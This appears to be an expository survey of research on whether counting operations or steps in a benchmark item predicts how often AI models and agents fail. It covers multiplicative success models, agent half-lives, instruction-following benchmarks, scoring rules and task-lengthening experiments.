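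For each model, Xue and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between steps and success, which runs from −1 to 1. On the hard tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (0.79) and o3-mini (0.22) tended to succeed when they wrote more steps, while DeepSeek-R1 (−0.58) and Qwen-QwQ (−0.52) tended to succeed when they wrote fewer. On the other 86 tasks, the correlations were close to zero for all six models.

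The hard-task correlations are based on very few successes. DeepSeek-R1 solved only two of the 14 tasks and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved four, so one more success could change either model's correlation considerably. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a reasoning-step count means the same thing for every model.

Xue and colleagues also changed the number of steps directly. When they asked models to lengthen failed reasoning by 10% to 100%, some attempts succeeded, but success didn't rise steadily with length. Shortening successful reasoning by 10% to 30% often did no harm on the easier tasks, but usually caused failures on the hard ones. In one case, cutting seven steps to four removed necessary steps that read the input file and wrote the result. Other steps may only repeat or recheck earlier work.

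In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) try to separate necessary reasoning from the rest. They define a question's difficulty for a given model as the length of the shortest opening part of its reasoning that is enough to produce the correct answer. They split the reasoning into steps at line breaks and make the model answer after zero steps, one step, two steps and so on. If the first correct answer comes after three steps, the difficulty is 3, even if the model originally wrote 30.

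On benchmarks of questions about images, models could often answer correctly with no reasoning steps, although they normally wrote many. The extra reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. With its full reasoning, the model MM-Eureka correctly answered 72.8% of the questions in MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised this to 82.4%. Caldarella and colleagues conclude that the length of a model's reasoning is a poor proxy for difficulty.

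Testing a model after every step gives it many chances to guess correctly, which could make questions look easier than they are. Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing isn't the main explanation. If it were, models should lose a correct answer more often on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier. Instead, the models lost a correct answer on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of open-ended ones. This is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't rule out some lucky guesses.

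A more serious limitation for anyone building difficulty tiers is that the measure requires running the model and knowing the correct answer, and is undefined when the model never reaches that answer. It therefore can't rank the questions that a model always fails, which are the hardest for that model.

### Counting steps in a workflow

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* uses a unit meant to depend less on how an agent clicks or types. It groups an agent's recorded actions into a hierarchy of goals. Several clicks might become "switch between colour themes", which is then part of "edit layout and theme". The complexity of a goal is the number of smallest workflow steps beneath it, however many clicks those steps took.

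Grouping actions into a hierarchy of workflow steps should remove some differences between interfaces, since ten clicks and one command can both become the same step. But the hierarchy still comes from a particular run, so an agent's unnecessary detour may add steps that another agent's run wouldn't contain.

To check the measure, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of pairs of tasks whose counts differed by one and asked which task in each pair was more complex. The model chose the task with the higher count in 82.6% of comparisons, compared with about 50% expected from random choice.

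This check measures perceived complexity, or how many steps a task seems to need. Because the model judged task descriptions rather than results, it could agree with the step count by judging tasks that sound longer to be more complex, even if agents failed those tasks no more often than others.

The researchers also plot agents' success rates against complexity. In software engineering, success fell sharply as complexity rose. These success rates are better evidence about difficulty than the 82.6% agreement, although the same procedure that divides each run into steps also determines whether each step succeeded.

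### What builders need to publish

Other people can reproduce an operation count only if the builder publishes the rules along with the number. At a minimum, they need:

- the unit, with a list of permitted operations and examples of borderline cases
- the rules for settings, merged edits, cancelled edits and repeated actions
- whether the count comes from the instruction, a reference solution or a recorded run
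- the reference solution or run itself, if the count comes from one, and the tools it could use
- who or what did the counting, and how often independent counters agreed
- the cut-offs for each tier, including any exceptions

Some of this is already common practice. Wang, Lin and Zhao store each CRIE-S instruction with its full list of edits and the final objects, so a reader can recalculate the count under a different rule. For *OSWorld-Human*, two computer science students checked each other's routes, then carried them out to confirm that the routes passed the benchmark's tests.

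A usable entry for the order request could be short: "The unit is one application command. Entering text in one cell counts once, as does copying a formula, regardless of the number of rows. Scripts are not allowed. The reference solution takes four operations: enter the heading, enter the formula, copy it down, and sort."

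## Why more operations should produce more failures

Jung and Jung (2025), in *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum*, go further than most benchmark builders and treat the number of steps as the core of difficulty. They want to train language models on easy examples before hard ones, which requires an efficient way to sort a very large collection. They propose having a strong "teacher" model solve each problem in numbered steps, then using the step count as the difficulty score. Problems could then be grouped into those with 1–3, 4–6, and 7 or more steps.

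Jung and Jung argue mainly by comparing adding 2 and 3, which takes one step, with an algebra problem, which may require substitution, factorisation and simplification. People find the algebra harder, and Jung and Jung conclude that the depth of reasoning a problem requires is the "core definition of cognitive complexity". But factorising alone is also harder than adding 2 and 3, so the example doesn't show whether the algebra is harder because of the number of steps or the kind of steps it has.

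They also consider the objection that models sometimes write long reasoning for simple problems. They reply that this is a fault in the reasoning, because a proper solution contains only the steps it needs. That makes the count hard to use, since checking a teacher's count requires already knowing the minimum number of steps.

Jung and Jung hypothesize that step counts agree with existing difficulty ratings, that training in order of step count works better than the alternatives, and that different teachers produce similar counts. They outline an evaluation but report no experiment. They also don't explain why an extra step should cause more failures, though this takes only basic probability.

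### Multiplying success rates

Suppose an item contains *n* operations and passes only if all of them are correct. This is all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose also that a model's chance of getting one operation right doesn't depend on whether it got the others right. If a model gets each of two operations right 95% of the time, then in 100 attempts it gets the first right about 95 times, and in about 90 of those it also gets the second right. In general, the per-operation success rates multiply:

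chance of passing = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If all the rates equal *p*, the chance of passing is *p*ⁿ. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves this formula and shows that *p*ⁿ is at most e^(−*n*(1 − *p*)). The table gives the chance of passing for two values of *p*.

| Per-operation success rate | 1 operation | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0% | 90.3% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 0.6% |
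| 99% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 36.6% |

Taking logarithms gives

ln(chance of passing) = *n* × ln(*p*)

so each extra operation lowers the logarithm by the same amount. A plot of log success against the operation count should therefore be a straight line, and a clear bend means that at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

Setting *p*ⁿ to 0.5 gives the length at which the model passes half the time, *n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*). This is about 13.5 operations when *p* is 95% and 69 when it is 99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula for any target success rate. They point out that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Here, raising accuracy from 95% to 99% makes that length about five times as great.

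If this account were right, an operation count would put items in the same order of difficulty for every language model, but the gap between easy and hard tiers would vary a lot from model to model. Suppose the easy items take two operations and the hard items take ten. A model with a *p* = 0.5 chance of getting each operation right would pass 25% of the easy items and 0.1% of the hard ones. A model with *p* = 0.999 would pass 99.8% and 99.0%, a gap of only 0.8 percentage points.

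### The half-life of an agent

Long tasks often have no obvious list of operations to count. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures length by the time a person would need instead. Ord's model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of that human time, however far into the task it is. Survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail, calls this a constant hazard rate. For a task that takes a person *t* minutes,

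chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If every operation takes a person the same time, this is *p*ⁿ in different units. With a half-life of 60 minutes and operations of 5 minutes, for example, *p* is about 94%.

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. The model also predicts that an agent will reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), 90% at a seventh and 99% at a seventieth.

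Ord's data come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which the research organisation METR tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. Ord drew half-life curves over METR's published results for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as METR's own curves, although the half-life curves have one adjustable number instead of two. Ord compared charts rather than running a formal statistical test, and called the results "merely suggestive".

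The fit is weaker for short tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks, so a constant half-life predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks, but METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Across models, METR found that the task length for 80% success was 4 to 6 times shorter than the length for 50%, whereas a constant half-life predicts about 3 times.

The blog post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead suggests that agents fail more often on longer tasks because these are more likely to contain one very hard subtask, and perhaps only the hardest subtask matters. In its model, each unit of a task's length has a random difficulty, the agent gets a number of random draws that reflects its ability, and it succeeds if its highest draw beats the task's highest difficulty. If an agent succeeds half the time on 60-minute tasks, this explanation predicts 80% success on 15-minute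 tasks, close to the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 33% on 120-minute tasks, where the half-life model predicts 25%. The post acknowledges that agents can also fail on easier subtasks, and that the half-life model ignores their ability to recover from small errors.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" after all. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter *k*:

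chance of success = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as length increases. The estimated *k* was below 1 for every agent, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

The difference is large at high reliability. With *k* = 0.6, an agent would reach 99% success on tasks about 1/1,200 as long as those it completes half the time, rather than 1/70 as long. Current data are not enough to tell which is right. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair.

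A curve with *k* below 1 can result from differences in difficulty between items, even if agents don't become more reliable as they work through a task. Suppose that half of a benchmark's items have a per-operation success rate of 99% and the other half 80%. With ten operations per item, a model passes 51% of items. With twenty, a single constant failure rate for all items would predict 26%, the square of that success rate, but the model passes 41% because it still passes 82% of the easier items. The failure rate per operation is constant within each item, but averaging over the items makes it appear to fall.

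Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. A success curve with *k* below 1 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Ord had raised the possibility of such a mixture in a footnote to the original half-life paper.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. If the failure rate within a task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a comparable two-hour task. If both runs succeed more often than that, doubling the length must more than double the risk. Zhao found this pattern in METR's older data for all five most capable models, and in the newer data for three of the five that allowed the comparison. But in a separate analysis limited to newer tasks that people had been timed on, none of ten models showed it clearly.

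Even this evidence depends on the first hour of a two-hour task being as hard as a one-hour task, which may be false. Zhao gave the model Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain had 48. A half-life is therefore best read as a rough summary of how average success falls with task length, not as a description of what happens during a run.

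### Changing the assumptions

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that every operation has the same success rate, that adding operations doesn't change this rate, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs an error. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for items with ten operations.

| Change | Example | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every operation succeeds 95% of the time | 59.9% |
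| Unequal operations within an item | Nine succeed 99.5% of the time and one 54.5% (average 95%) | 52.1% |
| Mixture of easy and hard items | Operations succeed 99.5% of the time in half the items and 90.5% in the rest (average 95%) | 66.0% |
| Errors always occur together | Either all ten operations succeed or all ten fail | 95.0% |
| Errors never occur together | No attempt contains more than one error | 50.0% |
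| Longer items make each operation harder | The success rate is 95% alone but 90% among ten | 34.9% |
| Errors make later errors likelier | The success rate drops to 70% after the first error | 59.9% |
| Repair | The model notices and fixes half its errors | 77.6% |

#### Unequal operations

Unequal rates within an item lower the chance of passing it, while unequal rates between items raise the average pass rate. Variation within an item is the more serious problem for an operation count. In the table's example, a model would pass an item containing only the hard operation 54.5% of the time and an item containing only the nine easy ones 95.6% of the time, yet the count would rank the one-operation item as easier.

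Real operations can differ even more than this. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short texts that met between 1 and 12 constraints, each checked by a fixed rule. On average, the models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time but wrote a sentence that correctly stated its own word count only 13% of the time, though each constraint would add one to an operation count.

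#### Correlated errors

When errors tend to occur together, fewer attempts contain one, so more items pass. *Odds Law* (2026) gives limits that hold however errors are related. The chance of passing can't exceed the success rate of the least reliable operation, and it can't fall below 1 minus the sum of the failure rates. For ten operations that each succeed 95% of the time, the limits are 95% and 50%, as in the table.

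Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. The main exceptions were constraints that depended on the same feature of the text. A model that wrote the wrong number of sentences, for instance, could break several constraints at once. A few such pairs had correlations of around 0.5.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) seems to disagree with Vasileva. It attributes much of the loss to interference and reports that about 12% of compatible instruction pairs fail far more often than their individual rates predict, although its confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6%. But Vasileva asked whether failures coincide among prompts with the same number of constraints, while *Instruction Stacking Collapse* compared how pairs perform with each instruction's individual success rate. Adding a second instruction could make the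 first harder without making their failures coincide.

#### Rates that fall as operations are added

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested the multiplication rule on writing tasks with up to ten instructions and coding tasks with up to six. They predicted how often six models would follow every instruction in a prompt, first by multiplying the success rates measured when each instruction was given alone, and then by multiplying the individual rates measured when the instructions were given together. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

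| Success rates multiplied | Writing, 5 instructions | Writing, 10 | Coding, 3 | Coding, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured alone | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
| Measured together | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Multiplication therefore worked well, but only with rates measured while the other instructions were present. Some rates were very different when an instruction appeared alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code within a length limit 97% of the time when that was the only style instruction, but only 2% when it came with five others. A benchmark builder who measures each operation separately and multiplies the results could badly underestimate how often models will fail the combined item.

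This may also affect *SWE-IF* (2025), a coding benchmark on which most advanced models score below 50% when they must follow three or more instructions. *SWE-IF* attributes the drop to multiplication and notes that even the best models score below 90% on a single instruction. But a 90% success rate on each of three instructions would give 73%. Multiplication alone would bring a model's score below 50% only if its rate on each instruction were under about 79%.

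The number of instructions can still predict a model's performance well once someone has measured how that model responds to different numbers of them. Harada and colleagues fitted a curve for each model using only the instruction count, and the average error on writing tasks was 4 points at five instructions and 2 points at ten. Extrapolating was less accurate, as curves fitted to results from prompts with up to five instructions missed the results for ten by an average of 15 points.

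#### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues found that models without a separate reasoning phase became more likely to make mistakes once their earlier output contained mistakes. This doesn't change the chance of passing under all-or-nothing scoring if the model can't repair errors, because the first error already fails the item.

But it can mislead someone who estimates *p* from a model's average accuracy. In the table's example, the model gets 95% of operations right until its first error and 70% afterwards, so its average over ten operations is about 90%. Raising that average to the tenth power gives a predicted pass rate of 35%, but the actual rate is 60%.

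#### Noticing and repairing errors

If a model fixes half its errors, its effective success rate per operation rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the task length at which it passes half the time doubles from about 13.5 operations to 27. In practice, the benefit can be much smaller. When Vasileva asked three models to check and revise their texts, the share of texts that met every constraint rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus.

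Retrying from scratch also has limits. Vasileva gave three other models five attempts at each prompt and counted a prompt as a success if any attempt met every constraint. If the attempts had been independent, the largest gains would have been 51 to 54 points. They were only 22 to 24, which suggests that a model often fails the same prompt repeatedly.

### Partial credit

The effect of length also depends heavily on how a benchmark awards points. A benchmark can pass or fail the whole item, or it can give partial credit for the fraction of operations that are correct. A third rule, suited to tasks where each step builds on the last, counts only the operations completed before the first error. The table shows the average scores of a model that gets each operation right 95% of the time, independently of the others.

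| Operations | All-or-nothing | Credit up to the first error | Credit for every correct operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 76.2% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 60.9% | 95.0% |

The model behaves identically in all three columns, yet length appears to have a severe effect in the first and none in the last. This is one reason not to compare the mild declines in *Complex-Edit*'s average scores with the steep drop in pass rates at *DeskCraft*'s top tier.

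Vasileva's results show the same contrast in real outputs. With one constraint, the two scores are the same by definition, and the 15 models averaged about 71%. With eight, they met 40.7% of the individual constraints but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of texts. Partial credit therefore fell by a little under half, and the all-or-nothing score by more than nine-tenths.

Neither of these averages can be calculated from the other. Raising 40.7% to the eighth power gives about 0.08%, roughly a seventieth of the true figure. The average combines strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones, and the strong models and easy combinations account for most of the complete successes. Across all prompt lengths, GPT-5.5 met every constraint in 64.2% of texts and Kimi K2.6 in 7.2%.

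The scoring rule can change which model looks better. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third of the 15 models under all-or-nothing scoring but eleventh under partial credit. It met 42.1% of individual constraints and every constraint in 39.4% of texts, so its failures were concentrated in very poor outputs. Llama 3.1 405B met more individual constraints, 46.4%, but its failures were spread across more texts, and only 12.4% of its texts met every constraint. Formatting may explain part of Gemini's concentrated failures, since Gemini marked its final answer as instructed only 47% of the time. When the marks were missing, the checks covered the whole response, where stray text could break many constraints at once.

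## Experiments that change the number of steps

A benchmark's easy and hard tiers usually differ in more than length, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of extra steps. A better test lengthens one kind of task and changes as little else as possible. Accuracy almost always falls in these experiments, but the results fit *p*ⁿ, the rule that success rates multiply, much less consistently. Many of the added failures are missing answers, skipped steps or guesses.

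### Arithmetic procedures

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 language models written procedures for simple arithmetic. Each procedure starts with two numbers, S1 and S2. Every step combines two earlier values by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division and names the result, as in "S6 = S5 * S3". The model must carry out the steps in order and return the last value, so it doesn't have to plan. A program generated 55,000 of these problems, with 5 to 95 steps.

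| | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 63% | 20% |
| Share of steps completed before the first error | 88.8% | 28.4% |
| First errors that involve state tracking | 22.5% | 36.3% |
| Wrong answers that contain no readable final answer | 28.8% | 43.1% |

Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, much less than *p*ⁿ predicts. A score of 63% at 5 steps implies a per-step success rate of about 91%, which would put accuracy below 0.02% at 95 steps. But the averages combine very different models and problems. Across all lengths, gpt-oss-120b answered 60% of the problems correctly and Mistral-7B answered 1.5%. Accuracy was also 35 points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division. Mixing easy and hard cases makes the failure rate per step seem to fall with length, so the average curve is weak evidence about whether *p*ⁿ holds for any one model.

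Panda and colleagues also checked the intermediate values written by the ten models that usually showed their work. The share of steps before the first error, which they call the "correct prefix", fell from 88.8% for 5-step procedures to 28.4% for 95-step procedures, although the number of steps in the prefix rose from about 4 to about 27. The fall is weak evidence that individual steps become harder in long procedures, because a model with a constant per-step success rate of 96% would have similar average prefixes of 89% and 25%. However, averaging over models could hide such an effect.

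Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but state-tracking errors became more frequent. In these, a model used the wrong earlier value, swapped two values or skipped a step. Some of the arithmetic slips were only small approximations. When Panda and colleagues accepted values within 1% of the right one instead of 0.1%, the correct prefix of Magistral Small rose from 51.7% to 85.1%.

They also varied the look-back, which is how many steps back a step's values may come from. Raising it from one to seven lowered average accuracy by about 24 points, a difference that a count of steps would not reflect.

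Some of the apparent effect of length may come from the answer format. The share of responses with a readable final answer fell by about 25 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps, although many of the unreadable responses would probably have been wrong anyway. The prompt probably contributed to the problem, because it asked models to show every step and also to output only the final answer between tags.

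Large numbers don't explain the whole decline either. Some multiplication problems produce values above 10¹⁹⁰, but accuracy also fell from 60% at 5–15 steps to 34% at 85–95 steps in procedures whose values all stayed below 100.

All 15 models have publicly available weights, and most are small, with 30 billion parameters or fewer. The results don't show how the strongest commercial models would do, or how any model would do with a calculator.

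### Following code without running it

*PACIFIC* (Dreyfuss, Abu Nassar et al., 2025) also tests chains of fully specified steps, but each step is a short function in Python, Java or C++, and each function's output is the next one's input. The model has to work out what the code returns without running it. One function finds the next perfect square after a number, and another shifts each letter back one place in the alphabet, so "IBM" becomes "HAL".

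One study tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on chains of 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 functions. Each chain length was paired with three target lengths for the final output, with 99 problems per combination. Accuracy fell as the chains got longer and, for chains of the same length, as the outputs got longer. At the hardest setting, almost every model scored 0%, and the best scored 28%.

Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the models that scored zero, even though it got more than 65% of individual functions right across the settings. Dreyfuss and colleagues conclude that combining instructions creates a substantial bottleneck. But if a model had an independent 65% chance of getting each of 15 functions right, it would pass only 0.2% of the problems, and probably none out of 99. The real calculation is more complicated, because an early mistake usually makes the later outputs wrong too. Still, a score of zero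 doesn't show that combining the functions adds any difficulty beyond what multiplying their individual success rates would predict.

As in the arithmetic experiment, missing answers became more common in longer problems. Two models can also fail the same long problem for very different reasons. gpt-oss-120b had the best average score, but most of its errors came from breaking the strict output format. Qwen3-235B generally kept to the format but gave wrong answers.

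Dreyfuss and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. The problems would be much easier for an agent that could run the code, and the number of functions might not affect its performance.

### Simple but tedious problems

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) looked for problems that a person would find tedious but not difficult. In one, a model counts how often certain words appear in a paragraph. In another, it picks which of four sets of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In a third, it plans a travel route that visits enough cities within a budget. A program can make any of these problems longer without adding a new idea.

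The table gives success rates at the smallest and largest settings for four of the seven models. Each figure is based on only about 20 problems. For word counting and travel planning, a model succeeded if any of five attempts was correct, so its scores are higher than they would be with a single attempt.

| Task | Smallest and largest setting | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
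| Word counting | 1 word in a short paragraph; 6 words in a longer one | 100% to 95% | 95% to 35% | 100% to 40% | 100% to 30% |
| Logical formulas | 4 levels of nesting; 12 levels | 100% to 35% | 100% to 35% | 98% to 35% | 75% to 17% |
| Travel planning | 10 cities, visiting 5; 20 cities, visiting 8 | 100% to 75% | 90% to 5% | 70% to 10% | 34% to 0% |

o1 seems almost unaffected by the longer counting problems, but only because they were still too short for it. Its success rate fell below 40% when it had to count at least three words in passages more than ten times as long. A builder who tested only the settings in the table would wrongly conclude that word counting doesn't get harder for o1 as it gets longer.

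The scores for logical formulas have a different limitation. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that scores 35% may be solving few of the problems. Guessing also means that *p*ⁿ, which falls towards zero as *n* grows, can't describe these scores without a correction.

In one case, accuracy rose with deeper nesting instead of falling. In a related task, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the correct negation of a formula from four options. With formulas written in single letters, it was right 15% of the time at 4 levels of nesting and 82% of the time at 12. Since 15% is below chance, the most likely explanation is a systematic mistake on the short formulas.

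Malek and colleagues attribute part of the decline to small errors that accumulate, as in the *p*ⁿ model. They also found that models lost track when keeping several counts at once, overlooked words in long passages and took shortcuts. In travel planning, models typically tried a few routes and then declared the problem impossible, or invented details that satisfied the constraints. A model that does this hasn't attempted most of the operations, so a small chance of error in each one can't explain its failure.

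The models in the table all date from 2024 or early 2025. Current models probably stay accurate on longer versions of these problems, but the earlier results are still a useful warning about tests that stop at too few steps.

### Repetitive desktop work

*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 office tasks that repeat the same work for each item in a batch, such as entering receipts into an expense report or marking exam papers and recording the grades. The tasks take people roughly 50 to 200 steps.

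Wu and colleagues scored the work by field, subtask and task. A field is a single entry, such as the amount on a receipt. A subtask is everything needed for one item, and a task is the whole job, including closing actions such as emailing the finished form. GPT-5.4, operating the computer directly, completed 68.3% of fields and 51.4% of subtasks but only 11.5% of tasks. No other agent completed more than 3% of tasks, while people completed 82.6%.

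They also split the tasks into two groups according to the number of steps that people needed. The table shows GPT-5.4's results.

| | Up to 100 steps | 100 to 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | 70.1% | 66.5% |
| Subtasks | 54.9% | 47.9% |
| Whole tasks | 16.2% | 6.8% |

The field score was less than 4 points lower on the longer tasks, but the task score fell by more than half, which is roughly what we would expect from multiplication. The two groups may also contain different kinds of work, so length might not be the only cause.

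The failures weren't independent. If they were, a model with a 51.4% chance of completing each subtask would have a 3.6% chance of completing all five in a task, even before counting the closing actions. GPT-5.4's actual score was about three times as high, although the number of subtasks varies. Its successes were probably concentrated in certain tasks.

An early mistake can also cause later ones. An amount in the wrong field may displace the next entry, and any wrong amount will make the total wrong. Wu and colleagues tried to limit this problem by giving each item to a fresh copy of an agent based on GPT-5, but the share of completed subtasks fell from 25.3% to 16.0%. When one copy left the form in a bad state, the next copy started from that state with no information about what had gone wrong.

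Many agents stopped too early. In one insurance task, GPT-5.4 processed two of five documents and moved on to the email. It then typed the subject into the "To" field, attached nothing and never sent the message. The task is long, as its operation count shows, but GPT-5.4's main error was deciding that the work was finished.

A demonstration helped much more than splitting the work. After a person showed the GPT-5 agent how to process a few items, it completed 41.2% of subtasks. The number of steps was the same, so much of the original difficulty evidently came from having to work out the procedure.

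### Many instructions at once

Adding instructions to a prompt raises the operation count in a different way, because the model has to satisfy all of them in one response. Harada and colleagues named the problem in an earlier paper, *Curse of Instructions* (2024), and proposed *p*ⁿ as the chance that a model follows all *n* instructions, where *p* is its chance of following a single one.

A single value of *p* is too simple, because in their later measurements GPT-4o's success rate varied with the type of instruction. When given one writing instruction at a time, it always included a title but hit an exact character count only 62% of the time. Its average over 15 types of instruction was about 90%, which would give a 36% chance of following ten at once. The real chance is probably lower, since success rates tend to drop when instructions appear together.

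The success rate per instruction can drop a lot as instructions are added. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed 88% of instructions when a prompt contained two and 66% when it contained ten. If *p* were constant, this share would stay the same however many instructions there were. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the drop from 88% to 66% would reduce the chance of following ten independent instructions from 28% to 1.6%.

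IFScale, a benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), extends the range to 500 instructions. Each instruction requires the model to include a particular word in a business report, so the operations are much more alike than a title and a character count. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that the best of the 20 models followed 68% of 500 instructions. Most errors at high instruction counts were omissions.

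The decline had three shapes. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed nearly every instruction up to a certain number and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined in a roughly straight line, and GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially.

IFScale gives partial credit, so a constant *p* would produce a flat line. The exponential curves therefore don't support *p*ⁿ, even though they resemble it. All three shapes show that the success rate for each instruction depends on how many others there are.

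The models in IFScale are from 2025 or earlier, so the number of instructions at which each one starts to fail is probably out of date. The sudden drop in performance for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a more lasting problem for anyone who sets difficulty tiers, because going from 10 instructions to 50 could make almost no difference to a strong model, while adding another 40 at a higher count could make a large one.

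*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested between 10 and 160 rules and also varied their format and position in the prompt. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, almost no response from any of the five models followed all of them, whatever the format. This is a weak test of *p*ⁿ because, if the formula holds, even a model that follows each rule 95% of the time will follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of its responses.

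How researchers check responses can change the result more than adding several instructions would. In one comparison by Harada and colleagues, cited by Kutomanov, a language model judge passed 65.7% of responses to prompts with ten instructions, while a program that checked the same requirements passed 21.3%.

Kutomanov's own experiment removes most of the differences between instructions. Each rule tells GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, and a program checks every replacement. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19. The number of rules a model can follow therefore depends on how often it has to apply them, even when the rules are nearly identical. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so the figures are less useful today than the method.

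### Errors that depend on the rest of the task

Even a decline that looks exactly like *p*ⁿ can have a different cause. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) gives models a written description of a maze and asks for the sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Some doors are locked, so the model may have to collect a key first. The length of a problem is the number of actions on the correct route, and a response passes only if it matches that route exactly.

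For each model, they fitted the curve

chance of success = e^(−*L*/*L*₀)

where *L* is the number of actions and *L*₀ is the length at which success falls to about 37%. This is *p*ⁿ in another form, with *p* = e^(−1/*L*₀). Gemini 2.5 Flash had an *L*₀ of 85.7, which corresponds to a 98.8% success rate per action. Llama-3.2-3B had an *L*₀ of 1.6, or about 54% per action. On a logarithmic scale the success rates fell in roughly straight lines, and Ramezanali and colleagues note that this suggests fairly independent errors. They report the same pattern for GPT-5.

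In longer problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash was substantially more likely to make its first error at an early step. If each action had the same independent chance of failure, a first error at step 5 would be equally likely in a 20-step problem and an 80-step problem. Ramezanali and colleagues suggest that the expected complexity of the whole problem affects the model from the beginning.

Both findings can be true, because the curve describes the total risk on a route, not where errors happen. Long routes could carry more risk at the start and less later, and the total could still grow in proportion to length. The fit is also approximate. The curve for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives 56% success on a 50-action route, but in a separate test on routes of 40 to 60 actions, without distracting facts, the model succeeded more than 70% of the time.

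Many failures came from leaving out necessary actions. Llama 4 Maverick seldom invented actions, but it left out more of the required ones as the routes got longer. Distracting facts also made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on routes of 40 to 60 actions fell to about 20% when the description contained as many misleading facts as useful ones, even though the number of required actions was the same.

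#### Calculating less

In mathematics, a model may fail longer problems because it carries out a smaller share of the work needed. For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated problems from templates and increased one quantity in each, such as the size of a matrix or the number of arithmetic operations. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini on 100 problems at each level. Accuracy fell from close to 100% to nearly zero as the quantity increased.

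They then examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to problems about the rank of a matrix, which a model can find by a fixed series of row operations. o4-mini labelled each line of the reasoning as a calculation, a guess about the answer or something else, and checked the calculations. Between level 1 and level 7, the share of the reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, while the share spent on guesses rose. The calculations were more accurate at higher levels.

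This is hard to reconcile with *p*ⁿ, because the model seems to have avoided many of the operations. But the result comes only from wrong answers, which could account for some of the rise in accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 gets most small matrices right, so its few wrong answers are likely to contain a calculation error. It fails most large ones, and many of those failures may have other causes. The finding is therefore stronger evidence for a drop in the number of calculations than for an improvement in their accuracy.

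In a task about distributing letters among containers, extra attempts raised success to nearly 100% at low levels but left it at zero at level 6. Sun, Hu and colleagues note that a standard algorithm needs to track only 36 states to solve their level-6 example. If the models were failing only because of independent slips, an occasional attempt should have been free of errors, so the repeated failure suggests that they were using the wrong approach.

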